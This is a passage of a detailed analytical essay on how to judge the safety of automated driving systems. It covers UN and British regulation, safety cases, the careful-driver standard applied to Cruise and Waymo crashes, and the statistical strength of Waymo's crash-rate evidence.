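The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum approved identical rules under two international agreements in separate votes in June. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. According to the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation under that agreement will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. It would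 then take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual acceptance.

According to UN News, the new rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, to show that their tests are credible and that the vehicle poses "no unreasonable risk", and to report on its performance after launch. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, similarly describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass-or-fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how national authorities judge the evidence. In the spring of 2026, officials were still drafting guidance on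 this and planned to revise it for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

None of these four documents requires a known cause for every failure. ISO 21448 comes closest, because it calls for identifying the triggering conditions of known hazards, but it too allows developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under all four, a company whose cars crashed less often than human drivers would still have to show that it had looked for hazards and dealt with the ones it found.

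### When a safety case is wrong

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they want to conclude that the system is safe. This gives them a reason to notice evidence in its favour and leave awkward assumptions unexamined.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, which had made people less careful about looking for faults.

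A safety case can also be wrong even when it is prepared carefully. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that control a system by majority vote, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it, and a safety case based on independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

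Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 2011 that engineers should state both a safety claim and their confidence in it. A small chance of being wrong can matter more than the claimed rate. Suppose the claimed rate is 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, but there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind it is false and the real rate is 4. The expected rate is then $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 4 \approx 0.3$, about three times the claimed rate.

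Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can challenge the assumptions and that monitoring on the road can expose the false ones. Review helps only if the reviewers check the case properly, and the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case endorsed it without doing so. A reviewer of a driving system would also need access to the developer's data and the expertise to question how the developer selected that data.

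Monitoring depends less on anyone's judgement of the argument. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives about four million miles a week. If the rate in its safety case was 0.1 serious crashes per million miles and the real rate was four, it would have about 16 in the first week instead of the expected 0.4, and the mistake would be obvious. Errors about rarer events take much longer to find. If the rate in the safety case was one death per 500 million miles and the real rate was one per 100 million, the fleet would average two deaths a year instead of 0.4, and the difference could take several years to detect.

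By then, people would have died in the crashes that provided the evidence. Monitoring can prevent these deaths when a fault also causes harmless incidents, as the closed-lane problem did, but it can't give early warning of a fault that shows up only in crashes.

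## The view that each crash is judged against a careful driver

After a crash, a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care, regardless of how many crashes he had avoided before. Some engineers and lawyers would judge automated driving systems the same way. On this view, if a careful driver would have avoided a crash, the company can't excuse it by pointing to crashes its cars prevented elsewhere.

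Two of the main advocates are Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that a system must have a positive risk balance, but add several conditions that it must meet however good its average is.

### Conditions beyond total harm

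Koopman and Widen, like Lin, object to shifting risk onto vulnerable people, such as children, road workers or people who have difficulty walking. They have a similar worry about the trade that Kalra considered, in which today's road users face more risk for the benefit of later ones. They call this trade ethically controversial and point out that the later benefit may never arrive.

They also object to hazards that recur in the same form, which Koopman calls "risk hot spots" in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. In Koopman's deliberately extreme example, automated cars replace every human driver in America, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each killed by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would rightly reject this outcome.

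A risk hot spot resembles a failure class because its incidents share a feature that engineers could address. A hot spot can exist before anyone has been injured. Koopman's examples include driving into flood water, blocking fire engines and entering closed construction areas, so on this view Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents would count against the company. He notes that the industry already uses the same idea against human drivers when it advertises that computers don't drive drunk.

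American recalls similarly tend to target a specific dangerous behaviour or design fault, whatever the vehicle's overall crash rate. Koopman says a car that crashes more often than its rivals for no identifiable reason would not normally face a recall. Recalls and the condition on hot spots therefore both depend on someone finding a pattern. If nobody found one in a company's failures, neither would apply, which gives the company less reason to look.

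Koopman and Widen's other conditions include following the industry's safety standards and addressing fairness and accountability. Koopman treats each condition as a threshold, so a very low death rate can't make up for running red lights. He sets the thresholds against good human driving rather than perfection, and he sees no reason to hold back a system that meets them all.

### The argument from negligence

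Negligence means failing to take the care an ordinary prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat. If a person had been driving, American courts would normally treat the breach of traffic law as negligence in itself, unless there was an excuse such as brake failure. Koopman and Widen want to hold the computer to the same standard and make the manufacturer liable for its negligence.

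A good record would not change the finding. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a clean forty-year record is still guilty if he gets drunk, runs a red light and causes a crash. His record may reduce the penalty, but the court decides guilt on the facts of that crash. Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a system that halves road deaths differently, unless lawmakers exempt it.

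Koopman and Widen's *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) turns this into a rule for liability. For each crash an automated system causes, a court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have done. The maker would be liable for the system's driving if and only if the system did less to reduce the risk than that driver would have done.

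This rule makes it possible to judge a failure that nobody can explain. Someone standing on the lowered tail-lift in the earlier example could show that a careful driver would have seen the plate and stopped. She would not need to know whether bad labels or an overactive filter had caused the strike, as she might if she had to prove a defect in the software's design. To prevent another strike, the company would still have to find the cause, but losing the case would give it a financial reason to do so.

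Koopman and Widen also don't want companies to dismiss a crash because somebody else was mostly to blame. In an example based on a real crash, a robotaxi turns left at night across the path of a speeding vehicle. The robotaxi predicts that the vehicle will turn, because it is in a turn-only lane. The vehicle goes straight instead, and the robotaxi stops in front of it. The speeding driver broke the law, but a careful driver would have waited a few seconds for him to pass. Koopman and Widen therefore want a system to do better than human drivers both on crashes it causes and on all crashes.

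### The British standard

The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the Automated Vehicles Act became law in Britain on 20 May 2024. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with them than they would otherwise be. The first aim sets a standard for how the vehicle drives, and the second is close to a positive risk balance. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already judges human drivers against the careful and competent driver.

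The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the principles, published on 17 June and open for comment until 9 September. The draft requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, though the Act would allow a higher standard. The department argues that this is already more demanding than matching the average driver, and that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way that a regulator could measure.

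There are ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- keep control at all times
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to road and weather conditions
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
- interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
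- interact safely with the emergency services
- drive itself only within the limits of its design
- suit the territory where it operates

Under the last principle, any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places. That would exclude an all-driver benchmark like the one Teoh and colleagues used.

The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a system has met such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. Officials would instead look for careful and competent behaviour in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one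 good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department expects vehicles that behave this way in assessment to be as safe as careful drivers in service. This assumption is reasonable for people, since someone who notices pedestrians throughout a driving test will probably notice them the following week. It is less reasonable for learned perception, because a network can detect every pedestrian in the test and then miss one in an unusual costume. The department left explainability out of the principles, saying that other parts of the regulations would deal with it better.

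The Act uses the standard to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself, so it does not adopt Koopman and Widen's rule for liability. But the department says the same list of behaviours could help officials judge a particular collision and decide on sanctions.

### Putting numbers on a careful driver

To say what a careful driver would have done in a given crash, engineers need a model of one. In the simplest version, the driver carries on at the same speed while reacting and then brakes at a constant rate. The speed at impact is

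$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2a\,(d - v_0 t)}$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting speed, $d$ is the distance to the hazard when it appears, $t$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the braking rate. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If $v_0 t$ is greater than $d$, the car hits the hazard before the driver brakes.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, uses a slightly more detailed model. When another car cuts in, the regulation's reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). By these figures, a driver travelling at 60 km/h can avoid a car that cuts in at 40 km/h if the gap is more than about ten metres when the risk first becomes visible. A crash counts as unavoidable under this model if the gap was eight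 metres, but an automated system that hits the car when the gap was twelve metres has done worse than the reference driver.

Waymo calls its own model NIEON, short for a driver who is not impaired and always has "eyes on" the conflict. The model's reaction time varies with the situation. Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of real drivers, who respond sooner when a scene suddenly contradicts what they expected than when the danger develops gradually. The model sets a demanding standard in one respect, because no real driver watches the right place all the time.

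NIEON is less demanding in another respect. Koopman points out that it considers the driver's response only once the conflict is visible. He wants the comparison to include whether the car had already slowed down because the situation looked risky. The difference matters in both crashes below.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car ran her over, stopped, and then started driving again with her trapped underneath. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies five things the car should have done better.

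The trouble began when the Cruise car accelerated towards the woman while she was still on the crossing, predicting that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The human driver in the next lane did the same. That shows the mistake is common, but not that a careful driver would have made it. Koopman thinks the Cruise car probably broke a California rule that requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian on a crossing, even one crossing against the signal.

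The car then detected the other vehicle hitting her but did not react until she landed in its own lane several seconds later. Koopman reluctantly says that a person who wasn't paying attention to the next lane might have done the same. A careful driver would surely have braked on seeing someone struck a few feet away.

The car hit the woman at nearly full speed after she landed in its lane. It could have stopped only by reacting faster than an alert human could, so a careful driver might have hit her too. From the moment she landed there, the car did roughly as well as a human driver. It did worse than a careful driver if the comparison starts when she was on the crossing, because a careful driver would already have been slowing down.

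A bystander called the emergency services, but as far as Koopman could tell, neither the car nor Cruise's staff did. A driver in shock might also have failed to call at first, so this omission is harder to judge.

After running over the woman, the Cruise car paused for a moment, then pulled away and dragged her along the road. Koopman argues that any reasonable driver would have remembered running over a person seconds earlier and felt the obstruction under the wheels. Cruise's recall filing the following month attributed the movement to software that had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. Engineers could therefore explain the failure and change the software, but the explanation did not make the driving any more careful. Cruise had also claimed a far lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, but on the view Koopman and Widen defend, that claim has no bearing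 on whether the car should have moved.

### The Waymo crash in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that she had suddenly come out from behind a tall SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also said that, based on its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so by Waymo's estimate the car did much better than a careful driver.

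In that comparison, the human driver starts at the same speed. The preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) suggests why a careful driver might have been going slower. The car was within the 25 mph limit, but it was in a school zone and about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran between it and the SUV in front. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off.

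The simple formula can roughly estimate how much a lower speed would have mattered. The statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times does not include the human driver's reaction time or braking rate, so this estimate assumes that he takes one second to react and that both he and the Waymo car brake at 0.774 g. Under these assumptions, the girl appeared about nine metres ahead, and braking about 0.28 seconds sooner reduced the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph.

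| Speed when the girl appears | Human driver | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 14 mph | hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | hits her at about 8 mph | stops about 1 metre short |
| 12 mph | stops about 1.5 metres short | stops more than 2 metres short |

In this rough calculation, driving 2 mph slower helps a human driver nearly as much as reacting as fast as the car. By the same calculation, the Waymo car would have avoided the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. She might also have crossed in front of a slower car, since she was running from its left and it struck her near its right headlight.

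None of this proves that Waymo's car was careless. Many people drive past schools at more than 17 mph, and a court might find that speed reasonable on a road with a 25 mph limit. But the 14 mph figure covers only what an attentive driver would have done after the girl appeared. A driver who had slowed because children might run out from the queue would already have been going more slowly by then. The draft British principles would support that wider comparison, because under them vehicles should respond to potential hazards as well as existing ones.

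NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January 2026 to examine whether the car used appropriate caution near the school, how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to the speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. The regulator asked Waymo how its cars detect children, how they decide which speed limit applies, and what the causes and mechanisms of any failure were. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

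No outcome of the investigation had emerged by 9 November, when *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentioned it alongside a newer one. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March.

### Crashes that never happened

One objection is that this test ignores the crashes a system prevents. In the earlier example, a fleet would injure 40 people where human drivers would injure 100. Suppose a careful driver would have avoided 10 of those 40 injuries. The 10 count against the fleet, but it gets no credit for injuring 60 fewer people than human drivers would. If lawsuits and bad publicity over the 10 force the fleet off the road, the city goes back to human drivers, who injure 100 people and don't meet the careful-driver standard either.

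Koopman concedes that giving no credit for prevented crashes may sound unfair. He defends it partly by predicting that people will ask whether they would have avoided a crash, and will answer with hindsight and too much confidence in their own driving. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that people should judge a system this way.

The legal argument is a better reply. The law doesn't let people offset the deaths they cause through carelessness with the lives they save, and a company has no better claim to do so than a surgeon or an ambulance driver. Liability also doesn't require the fleet to stop, since the company would pay for the 10 injuries and keep operating. If careless driving had caused 80 of the original 100 injuries, human drivers and their insurers would have faced claims for those 80. A fleet that is safer overall should therefore usually owe less than the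 drivers it replaces, unless courts award much more against a company than against a person.

The reply is weaker when the test decides whether a system may operate at all. Koopman says a system that breaches even one condition is unacceptable. A regulator who applied that rule strictly would keep the fleet off the road until the company had dealt with the 10 avoidable injuries, and people would get hurt in the meantime. Koopman accepts some of this harm. He expects the public to first accept systems that meet all the conditions, even if those systems initially save somewhat fewer lives.

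The three views rest partly on different values, but they also differ on five questions that evidence could help answer: how good the crash rates really are; whether those rates will hold for new software, new cities and larger fleets; whether engineers can characterise the failures of learned perception at all; whether anyone understands human error better than machine error; and whether explaining a failure makes people trust a system more, and whether the system deserves that trust.

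## How strong the crash-rate evidence is

Almost all the evidence on how often driverless cars crash comes from Waymo. American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024 that were or may have been serious enough to report to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, they couldn't tell whether that was many or few. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often a car crashes.

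### The Insurance Institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, supported the study by Teoh and colleagues, a July 2026 preprint. The study is more independent than Waymo's own analyses, although Teoh and Kidd had earlier co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from all operators. These covered only 977 separate incidents, since a company and its contractor might both have to report the same crash. The researchers then narrowed the set to 736 by dropping incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and some that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car.

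Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with the human crashes in police records. The researchers therefore read the company's account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to disregard the cost of the sensors, which can make a light bump expensive. They counted 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they found 900,509 crash involvements in police records from the same urban areas and years, over about 222 billion miles.

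These counts give the rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, luck could have moved Waymo's rate a little. Its 95% interval is about 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 64 or more crashes, and if it were at the upper limit, there would have been the same chance of 64 or fewer. Even the upper limit is far below the human rate.

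The crash rate depends much more on which crashes are counted than on chance. The researchers were confident that 25 of the 64 were worth reporting and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 gives a rate of 0.50, 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample, however minor, gives about 7.4, 83% above the human rate.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found them for 68% of the crashes they had counted as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they had ruled out. They concluded that their count was probably too high. That is debatable, because about 90 of the 577 incidents they ruled out showed signs of police involvement. In total, about 180 of the 736 incidents did, slightly more than the 159 in the count. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, its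 rate would be about 1.7, or 59% below the human rate instead of 68%.

The results differ between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

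Austin had two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little data to tell us much. The Phoenix result may slightly overstate the system's advantage over human drivers, because Arizona required drivers to report crashes causing $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas was $1,000. A lower threshold puts more minor human crashes into the police records.

The San Francisco result is the least certain of the larger ones. Waymo drove most of its miles there in 2024, when the human rate was 2.03, below the average of 2.40. Weighting the human rate by when Waymo drove gives about 34 expected crashes, and the difference between that and Waymo's 25 could plausibly be due to chance. But the human rate fell in 2024 mainly because the official estimate of miles driven rose by more than a quarter, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports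 mileage. The overall result doesn't depend on San Francisco. Weighting the overall human rate by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers it only from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

The study doesn't show whether Waymo's system, which relies partly on cameras, performs worse in the dark. Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but robotaxis probably drive more in the evening than ordinary drivers do, and the study had no mileage by time of day. If Waymo's cars drove 40% of their miles in the dark, they crashed about as often per mile by night as by day. If they drove only 25% of their miles in the dark, their crash rate at night was about double their daytime rate.

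Teoh and colleagues say their study's main weakness may be its reliance on their own judgement about what people would report. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the accounts they read. The areas also didn't match exactly, because the San Francisco region in the human data includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive.

### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It compares only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which avoids the question of which small bumps to count. The human crash rates are calculated from police records and official mileage for the same places, vehicle types and road types. The paper sorts crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent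 for Waymo, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and Waymo did not do significantly worse in any type. For the rarer types, this absence of a worse result is weak evidence, because the study could not have detected a moderate increase.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It says this amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Waymo (2026) had reported a 94% reduction on data up to March.

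The estimated 95% reduction is imprecise because it rests on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the reduction from the expected 58 could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement, provided that 58 is about right.

The count of three could also rise. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

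New crashes can change the figure just as easily. In Los Angeles in July, a car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Phoenix in November, a fast-moving oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). A similar crash happened in Atlanta in October, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If police class the injuries in all three crashes as serious, Waymo's total will double, although in each account another driver had lost control or was speeding.

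Injury crashes of any severity are common enough to compare by type. Waymo had about 183, compared with about 1,024 expected of human drivers:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
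| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers seem to have caused most of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Teoh and colleagues found the same imbalance in their earlier data. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% difference could be due to chance.

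Rear-end crashes are also where phantom obstacles would cause harm. The figures don't distinguish crashes in which the Waymo braked for nothing from ones in which it braked for a good reason and the driver behind was looking at a phone. But Waymo's cars don't seem to get hit from behind more often than human drivers' cars, which limits how large the problem can be.

For cyclists, Waymo reports 9 injury crashes instead of an expected 65, while Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% above the human one. The second figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times it, so the two results are compatible.

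### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. Human drivers don't report a scratched bumper, and Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph. According to Waymo's data release notes (2025), the threshold is now $1,000 of damage for some crashes, but companies must still report less damaging ones if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something. No records of human crashes follow that rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing its overall crash rate, covering crashes of every size, with that of human drivers.

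Even injury counts depend on how injuries are coded. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) first reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles. The journal version, published the following year, gave 0.6 for the same miles, a difference of about one crash. In October 2024, Waymo changed its own rule to include injuries of unknown severity. Airbag deployments leave less room for judgement. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

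Drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, its injury reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco may report a larger or smaller share of their crashes than drivers elsewhere. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably slightly understate how much safer its cars are.

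### Which human drivers, on which roads

The choice of area makes a bigger difference than the correction for missing reports. Without that correction, Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same rate that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo's benchmark is 1.69 in Los Angeles, compared with their 1.73, and 4.56 in San Francisco, compared with their 1.27.

Geography probably explains most of this gap. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban region, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive, and dense city streets have more crashes. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle because it compares the car with people driving in the same places. But more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers come from the San Francisco benchmark, so an error there would affect the overall result more than an error anywhere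 else.

Using the lower San Francisco benchmark from Teoh and colleagues instead of Waymo's reduces the overall improvement from 82% to 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes reduces it to 57%. Even in this deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's cars have fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

Waymo and human drivers may also use a different mix of roads within the same area. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the human records often omit the speed limit. If people do more of their driving on fast main roads, some of the reduction in serious injuries comes from where Waymo's cars drive. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because people crash more often late at night and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the added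 danger to robotaxis working then.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and crash protection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven vehicles overall. It had 90% and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

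Sober and attentive drivers would be a tougher comparison, but nobody records how many miles they drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites official figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. On these figures, removing all such crashes would cut the human fatal crash rate by at most 53.5%, even assuming that the causes never overlapped and that impaired driving took up no mileage. This limit is rough, because injury crashes may have a different mix of causes and police probably miss a good deal of distraction. Still, sober and attentive drivers would need an injury rate 82% below the average to match the one Waymo reports.

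### Fault, empty cars and mileage

All the rates so far count every crash a car was in, whoever caused it, so the human rate has to count every vehicle in a crash. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That works out to 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the lower figure would make it look nearly twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

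Waymo's advantage would be larger if we counted only the crashes each driver caused. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, human drivers in the IIHS study caused about 2.3 crashes per million miles. The Waymo car was, or may have been, the primary contributor to 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million miles, which is 91% to 96% lower, though this rate depends on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes.

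A crash rate can also miss harm, because a car that stops in a bad place could cause a crash without being counted in it. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either.

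Empty cars lower the injury rate however well they drive, because they have no passengers to injure. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars in California carry no passengers for about half their miles. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries. That is a good answer on the quality of the driving, but it doesn't account for the traffic that empty cars add. If half the miles are empty and replace no human driving, the injury reduction per useful mile is 64% instead of 82%.

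Finally, the mileage comes from Waymo. An error of a few per cent would hardly matter. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. An overstatement of that size would be hard to hide because the service's trips and vehicles leave many other records.

### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Kalra and Paddock derived the requirement of 275 million miles without a death from a formula. To show with confidence $C$ that its death rate per mile is at most $F$, a fleet must drive $n$ miles without killing anyone, where

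$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

Here $C$ is 95% and $F$ is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A death raises the requirement. For $k$ deaths, the distance must be long enough that a fleet no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer:

$$e^{-nF}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(nF)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles and two to about 578 million.

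These distances are enough to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers only if it has had very few deaths. For a fleet whose true death rate is only 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Their formula uses a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection hardly affects the 20% case, where the fleet would have had about a hundred deaths. But for a fleet whose rate is 80% lower, the formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

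Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco and the other was in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and found that Waymo's cars had driven fewer miles per death than American drivers, who drive about 80 million.

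That calculation overstates Waymo's death rate relative to that of human drivers. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death over the miles of both cars, but Raifman's method counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone. A better comparison is with how often human drivers are in fatal crashes. The police records in the IIHS study contain 4,895 such involvements on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anything from a tenth of the human rate to more than twice it.

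The later figures narrow this a little. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so its total of about three crashes by June 2026 allows for at most three fatal ones, unless some were on freeways or still lacked a police report. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers, they would still have had a 15% chance of three or fewer, and a 6% chance of two or fewer. It is reasonable to suspect that the cars kill less often, but no one has shown that they do. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, and Koopman doesn't expect a clear comparison until around 2 billion miles.

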